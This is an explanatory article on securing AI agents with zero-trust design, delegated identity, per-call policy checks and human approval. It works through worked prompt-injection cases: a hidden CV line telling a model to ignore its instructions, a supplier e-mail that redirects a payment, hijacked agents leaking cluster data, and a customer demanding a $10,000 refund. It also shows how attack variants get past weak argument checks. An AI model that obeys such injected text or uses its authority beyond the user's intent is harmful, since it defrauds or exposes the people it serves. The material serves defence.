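# Zero-trust architecture and human approval as security for AI-assisted workflows

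## What zero trust and human control mean for AI-assisted workflows

Zero trust is a security design in which a computer system decides each request based on the requester's identity, the circumstances and a written policy. No request gains access because of where it comes from or because an earlier request succeeded. Under human-in-the-loop control, an action waits until a person decides whether it may go ahead. Both ideas are older than today's AI models, and organisations now apply them to AI-assisted workflows, in which an AI model reads information and proposes or carries out some of the steps.

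An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending mail, running code or changing records. The number of such tools is growing quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. A growing share of these tools act on the outside world. An agent that misreads a document can do more harm than a chatbot that only gives a bad answer, because the agent can act on its mistake, for example by paying the wrong person.

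### One request, from message to effect

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an AI assistant to deal with a supplier's latest e-mail about an unpaid invoice. The program that hosts the model assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values (arguments) to pass to it. This first call fetches the e-mail, and the host adds its text to the prompt. A second call fetches the supplier's record, which the host also adds. The model then generates two more calls, one to change the supplier's bank details to those in the e-mail and one to release the payment. The host runs both unless something stops it.

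Untrusted text enters when the host adds the message, since anyone who knows the address can write to the mailbox. The record also contains untrusted text if suppliers fill in some of its fields through a web form. The output of any tool that a third party runs is also untrusted.

Surapani and colleagues describe this with two graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it can flow. A mailbox belongs in both because access to it requires authorisation and it contains text written by strangers. They therefore place the security decision at the tool call, where a plan becomes an external action, and they include calls that read data as well as those that write it. In the example, fetching the message does no harm by itself, but it makes the later payment dangerous.

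### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text, often hidden in material the model reads, that makes the model follow instructions from someone other than its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. Security specialists call this indirect injection because the attacker doesn't interact with the system and only writes something it will later process.

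The title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary field of a web page. Developers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the values to the database separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. Prompt-level safeguards, such as detectors, markings around untrusted text and training to ignore embedded commands, try to add a distinction between instructions and data that isn't built into the model. He hedges this conclusion because it rests on how models work rather than on measurements, and it doesn't establish how often a given safeguard fails.

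He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model can use the model's tools directly, and to limit the damage with deterministic checks, which are rules in ordinary code that give the same answer whatever the model's output. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. This rule would be safe in the accounts department, but an assistant that reads strangers' mail would lose the payment tool that the clerk wanted it for.

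David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

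Every check had worked correctly, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's command, and had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a resource and permit its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user never had that capability.

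With agents the term covers two situations that call for different remedies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* treats the case in which the user lacks the right. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes R for the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, and finds a confused deputy wherever

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

An employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, fetches it. Making the agent act with the employee's permissions instead of its own prevents this. It doesn't protect the accounts department, however, because the clerk may well have the right to change bank details, in which case the pair is in R and the change goes through.

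*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a broader definition that fits the clerk's case, in which injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker's purposes: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This is the harder of the two problems because a list of permissions doesn't record what the user intended.

### Zero trust and the path of a request

The standard reference for zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It traces the idea to "black core", a strategy of the US Department of Defense and its information systems agency that shifted attention from the network's edge to individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its place on the network. John Kindervag later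 coined the name "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. The older model relied on a strong perimeter, so an intruder who got past it could move from machine to machine with little hindrance. Cloud services and remote work then left many organisations without a single perimeter to defend.

Rose and colleagues explain the weakness with an airport. Passengers pass one security checkpoint, and afterwards everyone in the boarding area enjoys the same trust. Zero trust moves the checkpoint towards each resource and shrinks the area behind it. The publication sets out seven tenets, in substance as follows:

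1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication needs protection, and a place on the organisation's own network earns no trust.
3. Access to a resource lasts for one session and carries the least privilege that the task needs.
4. Policy is dynamic. It takes in the state of the requester, the application and the device, and may also weigh behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day.
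5. The organisation monitors the security condition of all its devices and systems.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the system may repeat them while the session lasts.
7. The organisation collects what it can about its systems, traffic and access requests, and uses this to improve its security.

They present the tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not reach in full.

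In a zero-trust architecture, the policy decision point decides whether a request may proceed, and the policy enforcement point carries out the decision. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which sets up or closes the connection.

In one of the publication's cases, an employee with a company laptop wants to reach the personnel database. Software on the laptop passes the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine. The engine evaluates the request, the employee's attributes and privileges, the condition of the laptop, the database's requirements, and current threat reports. It then grants or denies access and logs the decision. If it grants access, the administrator configures a channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database, for example by issuing a session key, and encrypted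 data begins to flow. The administrator closes the channel when the work is finished or when a security event occurs, such as a session timeout.

All messages about permission travel separately from the application's data, which is a considerable advantage for an agent. If a decision point receives only structured facts about a tool call, it never processes an e-mail that prompted the call, so the e-mail's wording cannot influence the decision.

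Zero trust does not transfer exactly to agents. NIST's model grants access for each session with a resource, but one session of an assistant may contain dozens of tool calls, some made before it read a malicious message and some after. Surapani and colleagues therefore want an access decision on every call.

### Why a valid identity is not enough

If the attacker wrote the supplier's message, ordinary zero trust may still allow a payment to the attacker's account, because all the information the policy engine receives is true. The assistant authenticates correctly, the clerk's role includes changes to supplier records, the laptop has its security updates, and the request arrives in office hours.

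Rose and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account has permission to reach, although zero trust confines the damage to that account's normal range of access. They also warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task on the attacker's behalf. Their warning concerned automated tools that administer network security, and it came two years before the term "prompt injection" was coined.

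*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same failure on the shared supercomputers of research institutions and calls it the "hijacked authorized agent". An attacker hides instructions in the header of a scientific data file or in a temporary directory that several users share. The agent that reads them runs with its user's login tickets and file permissions, so if the user works on three projects, the agent can open the data of all three. It can then send the data out through its encrypted connection to the model provider, which the cluster must allow for the agent to work. Li and colleagues call checks on who is making a request, and in what context, "necessary but insufficient".

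Li and colleagues' remedy is a profile of permitted behaviour based on the agent's task. It limits, for example, which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact and how much data it may send. In their tests, these constraints alone detected 75% of the attacks, and adding signatures of known attack patterns raised detection to 100%. The team built the attacks itself, so the 100% result is weak evidence of how well the system would detect attacks that avoid those patterns.

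The principles of zero trust still hold, and they already include least privilege for the task at hand. But the usual policy engine has only the user account, the device and the time, not the clerk's actual request or the origin of the new account number. A rule allowing payments only to bank accounts that have been on file for at least thirty days would stop the attack, but it would also block payments to an honest supplier who has just changed banks. Someone would then have to find out whether the supplier or an attacker wrote the message.

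### Forms of human control

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces three meanings of "human in the loop" to different fields. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human gives feedback that trains the system. Oversight is more complicated when agents ask their own users for approval, because the user is then also the overseer. For example, a clerk who wants to be done with an invoice must also judge whether the payment is safe.

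A human "in the loop" is usually contrasted with one "on the loop", who watches while the action proceeds and can stop it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that distinguishes the two by their causal role. A person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, which produces no output without them, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. Baum and Laux reserve the term oversight, in its normative sense, for the second arrangement, although much of the literature on agents also counts approval as oversight. For security, the practical difference is that if nobody responds, an action such as a payment waits when the human is in the loop but proceeds when the human is on the loop.

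The clerk can be asked to approve either an action or a plan. An action is one tool call with its arguments, including the new account number. A plan is something like "read the message, update the record, pay the invoice", which would describe a legitimate run of the workflow equally well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument.

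*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control, where a person approves each action, as the strongest form of human control but also the slowest. It considers such approval liable to become rubber-stamping as volume rises, and impossible for an agent that works through a long task. On-the-loop control, where a person watches the agent instead, is weakened as that person's attention fades. A common compromise is the escalation trigger. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that runs freely until it meets a specified signal of risk, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then halts for a person.

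Someone has to choose those signals in advance, which is also a form of human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents produce streams of small actions with no clear point for a person to step in, so the responsible person should set rules, constraints and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. A finance manager who writes the thirty-day rule exercises human control over every later payment, and the zero-trust policy engine applies the rule without the manager being present.

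Reviewing actions afterwards, in logs or audits, cannot by itself prevent them, so it suits actions that someone can reverse. A changed record is easy to restore, but money sent by bank transfer may be impossible to recover by the time anyone reads the log.

### The guidance of six national agencies

Governments have begun to issue advice on agents that draws on both designs. Singapore launched a governance framework for them in January 2026, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as guidance to organisations on technical and non-technical measures. On 1 May, as CISA (2026) announced, cyber security agencies from five countries followed with the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it together with CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure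 Security Agency), the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It addresses government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and sorts the risks into five kinds:

- Privilege risks come from agents that hold more access than their work requires. The guidance illustrates them with a procurement agent that becomes a confused deputy.
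- Design and configuration risks come from choices made at set-up, such as unvetted components, poor separation between systems, or permissions that the system checks once and never again, as in a scenario about support tickets.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways their developers did not foresee. In the agencies' example, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it, although the insider has no such right.
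- Structural risks lie in the connections between agents, tools and data, through which one fault or one malicious tool can spread.
- Accountability risks arise where a chain of agents and incomplete logs make it hard to establish what caused an action.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage the security of AI agents within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that an AI system runs on software, hardware and networks like any other, and they refer readers to NIST's zero trust publication. They also recommend human control before, during and after execution, with system designers or operators, not the agent, deciding when approval is necessary. These recommendations are based on the agencies' judgement. The guidance includes no measurements of how well they work, and the agencies acknowledge that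 methods for evaluating agents are still immature.

Its most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is slightly at odds with its detailed recommendations on approving high-stakes actions, since a low-risk task should not include any. The recommendations are probably there because tasks do not stay within their description, and the agencies ask for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to something riskier by itself. Read strictly, the advice would let the assistant in the accounts department summarise the supplier's message and perhaps draft a reply, provided the contents were not sensitive, but not change the bank details or release the payment.

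## Agent identity and delegated authority

If the company lets its assistant work in the supplier database instead of only summarising messages, someone must decide which account the assistant uses. The quickest choice is the clerk's own account. In the August 2026 NIST post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo report that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. Security professionals have long warned against sharing passwords.

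### The trouble with a borrowed login

An assistant that logs in with a person's account gets all of that person's permissions. If a clerk can approve expenses and edit several thousand supplier records, an assistant using the clerk's login can do the same, even when its task concerns one invoice. The database cannot apply a stricter rule to the assistant, because it receives the same account name either way. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* (2026) gives the example of an acquisition specialist with access to several document repositories. An agent that summarises documents in one of them may need to read only a single dataset, and does not need to modify records or query unrelated systems.

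A borrowed login also makes the log ambiguous. After a fraudulent payment, the log would show that the clerk's account changed the bank details at 10:42, but the entry would look the same whether the clerk typed the number, the assistant followed the clerk's instructions, or the assistant followed instructions hidden in the supplier's e-mail. If the clerk blamed the assistant, investigators could not tell from the log whether that was true. The log lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which means that whoever carried out a transaction cannot plausibly deny it later. NIST names financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas that depend on it.

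Instead of giving the agent the clerk's password, some developers give it an API key, a fixed string that a service accepts in place of a login. The key does not establish who is calling, since anyone who obtains it can use it, and it typically gives broad access. According to NIST, such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs on a developer's computer under the developer's account has the same defects as a borrowed login, even if no one shared a password.

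### From registration to expiry

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and to maintain a trusted registry. Services refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and staff periodically compare the registry with the agents that are actually running. This comparison would reveal, for example, an assistant that a department installed for a trial and forgot.

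The registry entry also links the agent to an accountable owner, who may not be its user. For example, the head of accounts might own the assistant for years, while the clerk uses it for ten minutes. The owner sets the limits on what the assistant may ever do, and the clerk's request determines what it may do within those limits at the time.

The assistant must then authenticate by signing data from the current connection with its private key, so an attacker cannot authenticate by replaying an earlier exchange. The Directorate recommends mutual transport layer security for calls between agents and services, under which the service also proves its identity to the agent.

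The clerk logs in as usual and asks the assistant to deal with the invoice, but doesn't give the assistant a password. An authorisation server authenticates both of them and issues an access token, a signed statement that the assistant attaches to its requests. OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for this. The Model Context Protocol mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a NIST concept paper.

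Traditional OAuth tokens describe permissions with broad labels fixed in advance, such as "write to suppliers". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for permission for one particular transaction. A token for paying the clerk's invoice might contain the following, with plain words in place of the technical field names:

| Field | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server | The payment service accepts the token only if this server's signature is valid. |
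| User | The clerk | The clerk's own limits apply to the payment. |
| Agent | Accounts assistant, instance 12 | The log records the assistant as the actor, and the company can block this instance without locking out the clerk. |
| Audience | Payment service | The mail server and the supplier database reject the token. |
| Action | Release payment of invoice 2291 | The assistant cannot pay another invoice or edit a record. |
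| Limits | At most €4,800, to the account on file | A larger sum or a different account fails. |
| Key | Fingerprint of the assistant's public key | Someone who copies the token cannot use it without the matching private key. |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | The assistant must then obtain a new token. |

This token doesn't allow the assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The assistant would need a second token, addressed to the supplier database. If the company never lets agents alter bank details, it can have the authorisation server refuse that token, and the attack fails. But if the company permits such changes at a clerk's request, the server issues the token and the assistant enters the attacker's account number. Restricting payments to the account on file no longer helps, because the attacker's account is now the one on file. Preventing this requires checking the individual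 tool call, including where the account number came from, before allowing it.

The Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. Expiry protects mainly against theft. If a token lasts ten minutes, a copy in a log file is useless after that. Expiry does little against an attacker who is steering the assistant while it works, because the assistant can renew its token until the task ends.

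The hardest step is narrowing the token, because someone must know beforehand what the task will require. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions it cannot fully predict at deployment. A token that is too broad recreates the borrowed login, while one that is too narrow makes the assistant keep stopping to ask for more access, and NIST warns that users then click "allow" by reflex. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent ask its user for further input through a function called elicitation. An agent could use it to ask for the user's password, which would bring back the original problem. Under the protocol, elicitation should not be used for sensitive information.

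### When one agent delegates to another

Many workflows use several agents, and each handover is a chance for authority to grow. A simple rule prevents this. Write U for the set of actions that the user may perform, Gₖ for the actions that the previous party passes on at step k, and Aₖ for the most that agent k may ever do under its registration. The authority Pₖ of agent k is then

P₀ = U, Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ ∩ Gₖ ∩ Aₖ.

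An action belongs to Pₖ only if it belongs to all three sets on the right, so no agent can hold more authority than the one before it. An agent's authority also cannot outlast that of the agent before it if each token expires no later than the token it derives from.

Restricting an agent's permissions limits what it can do directly, but doesn't make its output trustworthy. Suppose the assistant passes the invoice, a PDF, to a second agent that extracts the figures, and grants it permission to read only that file. If hidden text in the PDF causes the second agent to request a payment, the payment service rejects the request because the agent's token doesn't include that permission. But the second agent can still return a false account number to the assistant, which does have permission to pay.

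The user's access limits have to apply at every step in the chain because a later agent may have wider access than the user. Suppose the clerk's assistant asks the company's reporting agent, which can read the payroll, what a department costs. If the request identifies only the assistant, the payroll system checks only the reporting agent's authorisation and returns salaries that the clerk has no right to see. This is Hardy's confused deputy with an additional intermediary. If the request also identifies the clerk, the payroll system can apply the clerk's limits as well and refuse the request.

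According to NIST, the developers of the Transaction Tokens specification are working on ways to carry this context through chains of people and agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let an agent delegate only with approval, an explicit expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. An investigator could use that record to trace a payment from the payment service back to the clerk.

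The rule for sets of permissions has a gap, which Booth and colleagues raise as a question about combined data. The clerk may be allowed to see both a department's headcount and its total wage bill. If the department has one employee, an agent that reports both figures discloses that person's salary, even though it had permission for each query.

### What OAuth, SPIFFE and attestation prove

A valid OAuth token proves that the authorisation server granted the permission written in it. Ordinary tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, so they don't prove who is calling. The key field in the example addresses this by using Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an additional protocol that requires the caller to show that it holds the matching private key. Even then, the token is evidence that the clerk's request justified a certain permission, but not that the clerk wanted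 the particular action the assistant is using it for.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives cryptographic identities to workloads, or running programs. Its companion software, SPIRE, includes functions for checking a workload. With a SPIFFE credential, the assistant can prove that it is the program registered as the accounts assistant and not another program using that name. The credential doesn't establish whom the assistant is acting for or what it may do, so an organisation would normally combine it with OAuth.

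The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend attestation, in which agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This can detect a program that an attacker has replaced or altered, but an assistant hijacked by prompt injection would still pass the check, because the malicious text enters as data and leaves the code unchanged.

### Attesting behaviour on supercomputers

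AEGIS, a design Li and colleagues published in November 2026, applies attestation to an agent's behaviour. It signs the agent's profile of permitted behaviour and binds the profile to the cluster scheduler's job number, so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

On each machine, a probe in the operating system's kernel records six kinds of system call, including those that open a file, connect to an address or start a program. Once a second by default, AEGIS signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes to a location and another reads from it shortly afterwards, because two hijacked agents could pass data this way. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the job, withdraws its file access, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

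Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on one real machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected every attempt. The median delay was about half a second because the team launched each attack midway through the one-second interval. The median amount of data sent out before detection was between 50 and 519 bytes, which is a negligible part of a genomics dataset but enough to leak a password or an access key. The verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time. In tests that only opened or read files, the probe added 24% to opening time and 28.3% to reading time, which the team treats as upper bounds.

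The other results come from a controlled test program with prepared attack traces. The 75% detection rate without attack signatures means three of four attacks were detected. A minimal policy that checked only file paths detected none, and three conventional defences (network data-loss prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox) each detected two. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions across six workflows, but this is a small sample. Even if the 42 actions had been randomly selected from real work, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

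AEGIS detects a violation after it has happened, so it limits the damage but doesn't prevent the first step. It also depends on the quality of the profile. Users can write one themselves, choose a template or have a language model infer one from the task description, and Li and colleagues say that sites with high security needs must still have a person review the result. They assume that the kernel, the collector on each machine and the scheduler are trustworthy, and they haven't shown that the central verifier can handle thousands of machines. In the accounts department, a profile for handling invoices might well permit both the change to the supplier's record and the payment, so the fraud would not violate it.

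### The procurement agent

In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contract repositories, and evaluates these permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to modify contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions run under a trusted identity.

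Several identity controls would have made little difference here. The agent already had an identity, and if its credentials had been short-lived, it would have renewed them while the attacker continued to work through it. The agent's code would have passed attestation, because the attacker changed a tool and not the agent. A similar check on the tool might have revealed the compromise. Checking permissions before every action would have produced the same result as the check at deployment, since the agent's standing permissions covered contracts and payments.

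Limiting the agent's authority to the current task would have reduced what the attacker could do. If the compromised tool looked up delivery dates, the agent would hold a token for reading one order, and the contract system would reject that token for an amendment. The attacker would have to wait for a task that included a payment and could then abuse only that payment, within the token's limits. This works only if the authorisation server issues tokens in response to a user's request or an approved schedule. If it issued them whenever the agent asked, a hijacked agent could get a token for anything. The agencies therefore say that agents should not be able to modify their own privileges.

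The agencies also describe the attacker sending crafted requests that make the agent do things a normal user could not. Attaching the user's limits to each request would block these, unless the attacker had an account with wider rights. A record of the chain of grants could have helped people notice the attack sooner, though not stopped it, because it would have shown payments that no user had requested.

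### NIST's position and its project

In their August post, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that agents mostly revive old problems of identity management, and that organisations should treat each agent as a separate entity with its own identifier, credentials and permissions. They say organisations can implement short-lived, tightly limited tokens with existing standards. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members include technology companies, banks and security vendors, was more cautious in its March submission to NIST. It described the identity infrastructure on which agents depend as "still maturing in its use and deployment", and pointed to a gap between what people expect of that infrastructure and what organisations have deployed.

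Another objection, from a reader's comment under NIST's post, is that an agent can change tools, delegate or find another route to its goal after receiving permission. The organisation can then lose track of whether the work remains within what the user intended, even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even a strictly limited agent may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or using forgotten credentials it finds, and they don't claim that identity solves the problem.

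The project behind the post is run by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. Booth and colleagues opened the project with a concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. They proposed starting with agents inside organisations, where there is more control over the agents and the systems they use, and excluding external agents from untrusted sources. Their possible use cases were everyday office work, security analysis, and software development. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses.

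FedScoop reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration of how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents in DevSecOps, an approach to software development that builds security checks into each stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), the ten tenets require each agent to have a separate identity that others can trace to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also call for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter, and for keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. Preventing a confused deputy requires combining several of these measures, including delegation, least privilege and deterministic access decisions.

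NIST acknowledges in the same account that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Consumer agents are especially difficult because a bank has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to distinguish it from the customer. In November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The centre plans to finish with a practice guide containing example implementations and lessons from its laboratory. Until it has run the demonstrations, its advice is based on experience with human and machine accounts and on the comments it received, without measurements of how well the controls work for agents.

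## Authorising each action outside the model

A valid token doesn't stop the assistant from entering an attacker's account number, so the accounts department also needs a deterministic check on each tool call. A component that makes such checks is called a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

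### From proposed call to decision

The policy enforcement point intercepts each tool call the model proposes before anything runs. Its code first converts the arguments to a standard form, because the same value can be written in many ways. For example, the file path "reports/../payroll/salaries.csv" begins in the reports folder but leads to the payroll folder, and a single recipient field can contain three addresses separated by commas. The policy decision point then checks the call against the policy and against facts such as who the user is, what the user asked for and what untrusted material the agent has read.

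```
when the model proposes a call (tool, arguments):
    args     = standard_form(arguments)
    facts    = user, agent, task, origin of the data
    decision = policy(tool, args, facts)
    log(tool, args, facts, decision)

    if decision is ALLOW:  run tool(args)
    if decision is ASK:    hold tool(args) until a person decides
    otherwise:             block the call and return an error
```

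The tool should receive the arguments in their standard form, because it might interpret the original text differently from the code that checked it. The facts have to come from a source other than the model, because a hijacked model could supply false ones. The last line blocks any call that no rule covers.

The enforcement point protects only the calls that pass through it. MCP Guardian (Kumar, Girdhar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the function that invokes tools under the Model Context Protocol, so every call made that way passes through it. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools. The proxy requires no change to the agent's code, but it cannot check tools built into the agent. Developers can have Progent check those tools too by adding a few lines to the agent.

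Blocking a call does not have to end the task. By default, Progent returns an error that gives the reason and repeats the user's request, so the agent can try another way. A rule can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

### Four strengths of policy

The protection depends on how precise the policy is. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built four increasingly strict monitors and counted how many of 33 effective attack variants each would admit. To see how the monitors differ, suppose the clerk asks the assistant to e-mail billing@northmill.example to confirm a payment date, but the supplier's message contains hidden instructions to send the company's supplier list to an attacker.

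The weakest policy is a list of allowed tools. The task requires the mail tool, so the policy allows any message to any address, including the message carrying the supplier list. It would block a file deletion prompted by hidden text, since the task doesn't need the deletion tool. The monitor enforcing this policy allowed 27 of the 33 variants.

Simple argument checks also look at the values in the call. A rule might require the recipient's address to end in "northmill.example", but an attacker can register "evil-northmill.example", which ends the same way. If the code examines only the first address, an attacker may also be able to add a second after the legitimate one. The monitor using these checks admitted 18 variants. MCP Guardian's argument checks are similarly simple. They search for known patterns such as database commands, destructive shell commands and references to sensitive files,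 and an ordinary e-mail to the wrong person contains none of these.

Hardened checks split the list of recipients, extract each domain and require it to match the permitted one exactly. Six variants passed these checks. In the example, the supplier list can still go to another mailbox at Northmill, so an attacker who had taken over an employee's account there could receive it.

The strictest policy uses task-bound permissions, which cover only the tools, targets and values needed for the current request. The assistant may write only to the billing address, and a further rule on confidential data prevents it from sending out the supplier list at all. The monitor enforcing this policy let one variant through, and it would still allow an e-mail to the right address with the wrong payment date.

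In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, simple and hardened checks performed alike against attackers who did not vary the arguments. An attacker who varied them, with up to 25 attempts, succeeded in 84.6% of campaigns against the simple checks and 30.8% against the hardened ones. A company that tests its rules with a fixed set of attacks could therefore miss the weakness of the simple checks.

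The test's design partly explains the result for task-bound permissions. The researchers gave the monitor for those permissions the same list of authorised actions that they used to judge whether an attack had succeeded. In practice, someone has to derive the permissions from a request in ordinary language, or set limits that apply to every request.

### Google's refund agent

Google chose fixed limits for a customer support agent that it published as open-source code in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes the design. Normally, the agent reads a return request, writes a short Python script to calculate the restocking fee, records the refund in a database and sends a confirmation. In the demonstration attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000 and run code that reveals the server's environment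 variables, which may include API keys.

A gateway between the agent and the systems it can affect applies fixed rules to incoming messages and outgoing tool calls. It can match known jailbreak phrases, find card numbers and secrets, and enforce transaction limits. A customer can get around a phrase filter by rewording a demand for $10,000, but the amount would still exceed the transaction limit. However, a flat limit of $500 would allow a $400 refund on the $149 order. Capping the refund at the price paid would prevent this, provided the gateway looked up the price itself.

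The signed database writes help detect tampering. The agent signs each change with its own key, and the database verifies the signature before saving the change. If an intruder later changes a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alert. The signature does not verify that the original amount was right. If the gateway had allowed a $10,000 refund, the agent would have signed it and the database would have accepted it.

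The demanded code runs in the isolated code runner, which stops any script after five seconds and has no network access, so the script cannot send keys to the attacker's server.

In this case the attacker is the user. A permission derived from the customer's request would authorise the refund the customer demanded, so the company has to set the limit. For Progent, Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and the attacker controls only the material the agent reads. That is reasonable for the clerk's assistant, but it fails for an agent that takes instructions from the public.

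Google recommends running automated tests of the rules after every change to the prompt or model. The published code includes attack scenarios that developers can run, but Help Net Security reports no measured success rates.

### Taint tracking

The clerk's case depends on where the new account number came from, which taint tracking records. Narisetty and colleagues relate taint tracking to K. J. Biba's 1977 model of data integrity. As they apply it, an agent that reads untrusted material drops to a lower integrity level and may not authorise an action that requires a higher one.

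The simplest version marks the whole session. Once the assistant has opened the supplier's e-mail, stricter rules apply to every later call. This is easy to add to an existing agent, but a mail assistant will operate under the stricter rules most of the time. A more precise version marks each piece of data, so it can block a payment to an account taken from the e-mail but allow one to an account taken from the company's own records.

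FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses labels for integrity and confidentiality. Its planner carries the labels as data moves between tools, and ordinary code checks them before a tool call takes effect. Someone has to label the data sources beforehand. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats an unlabelled source as trusted. If the company added a web form for suppliers and nobody labelled it, an account number typed into that form would be trusted as much as one from the finance department.

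CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in the same year, also controls the plan. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

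For the clerk's invoice, the program might fetch the e-mail, extract the amount and account number, and call the payment tool. Hidden text in the e-mail cannot add a step, because the model that writes the program never reads the e-mail. The text can still make the quarantined model return a false account number, but the policy can catch this because the number is labelled as coming from the e-mail.

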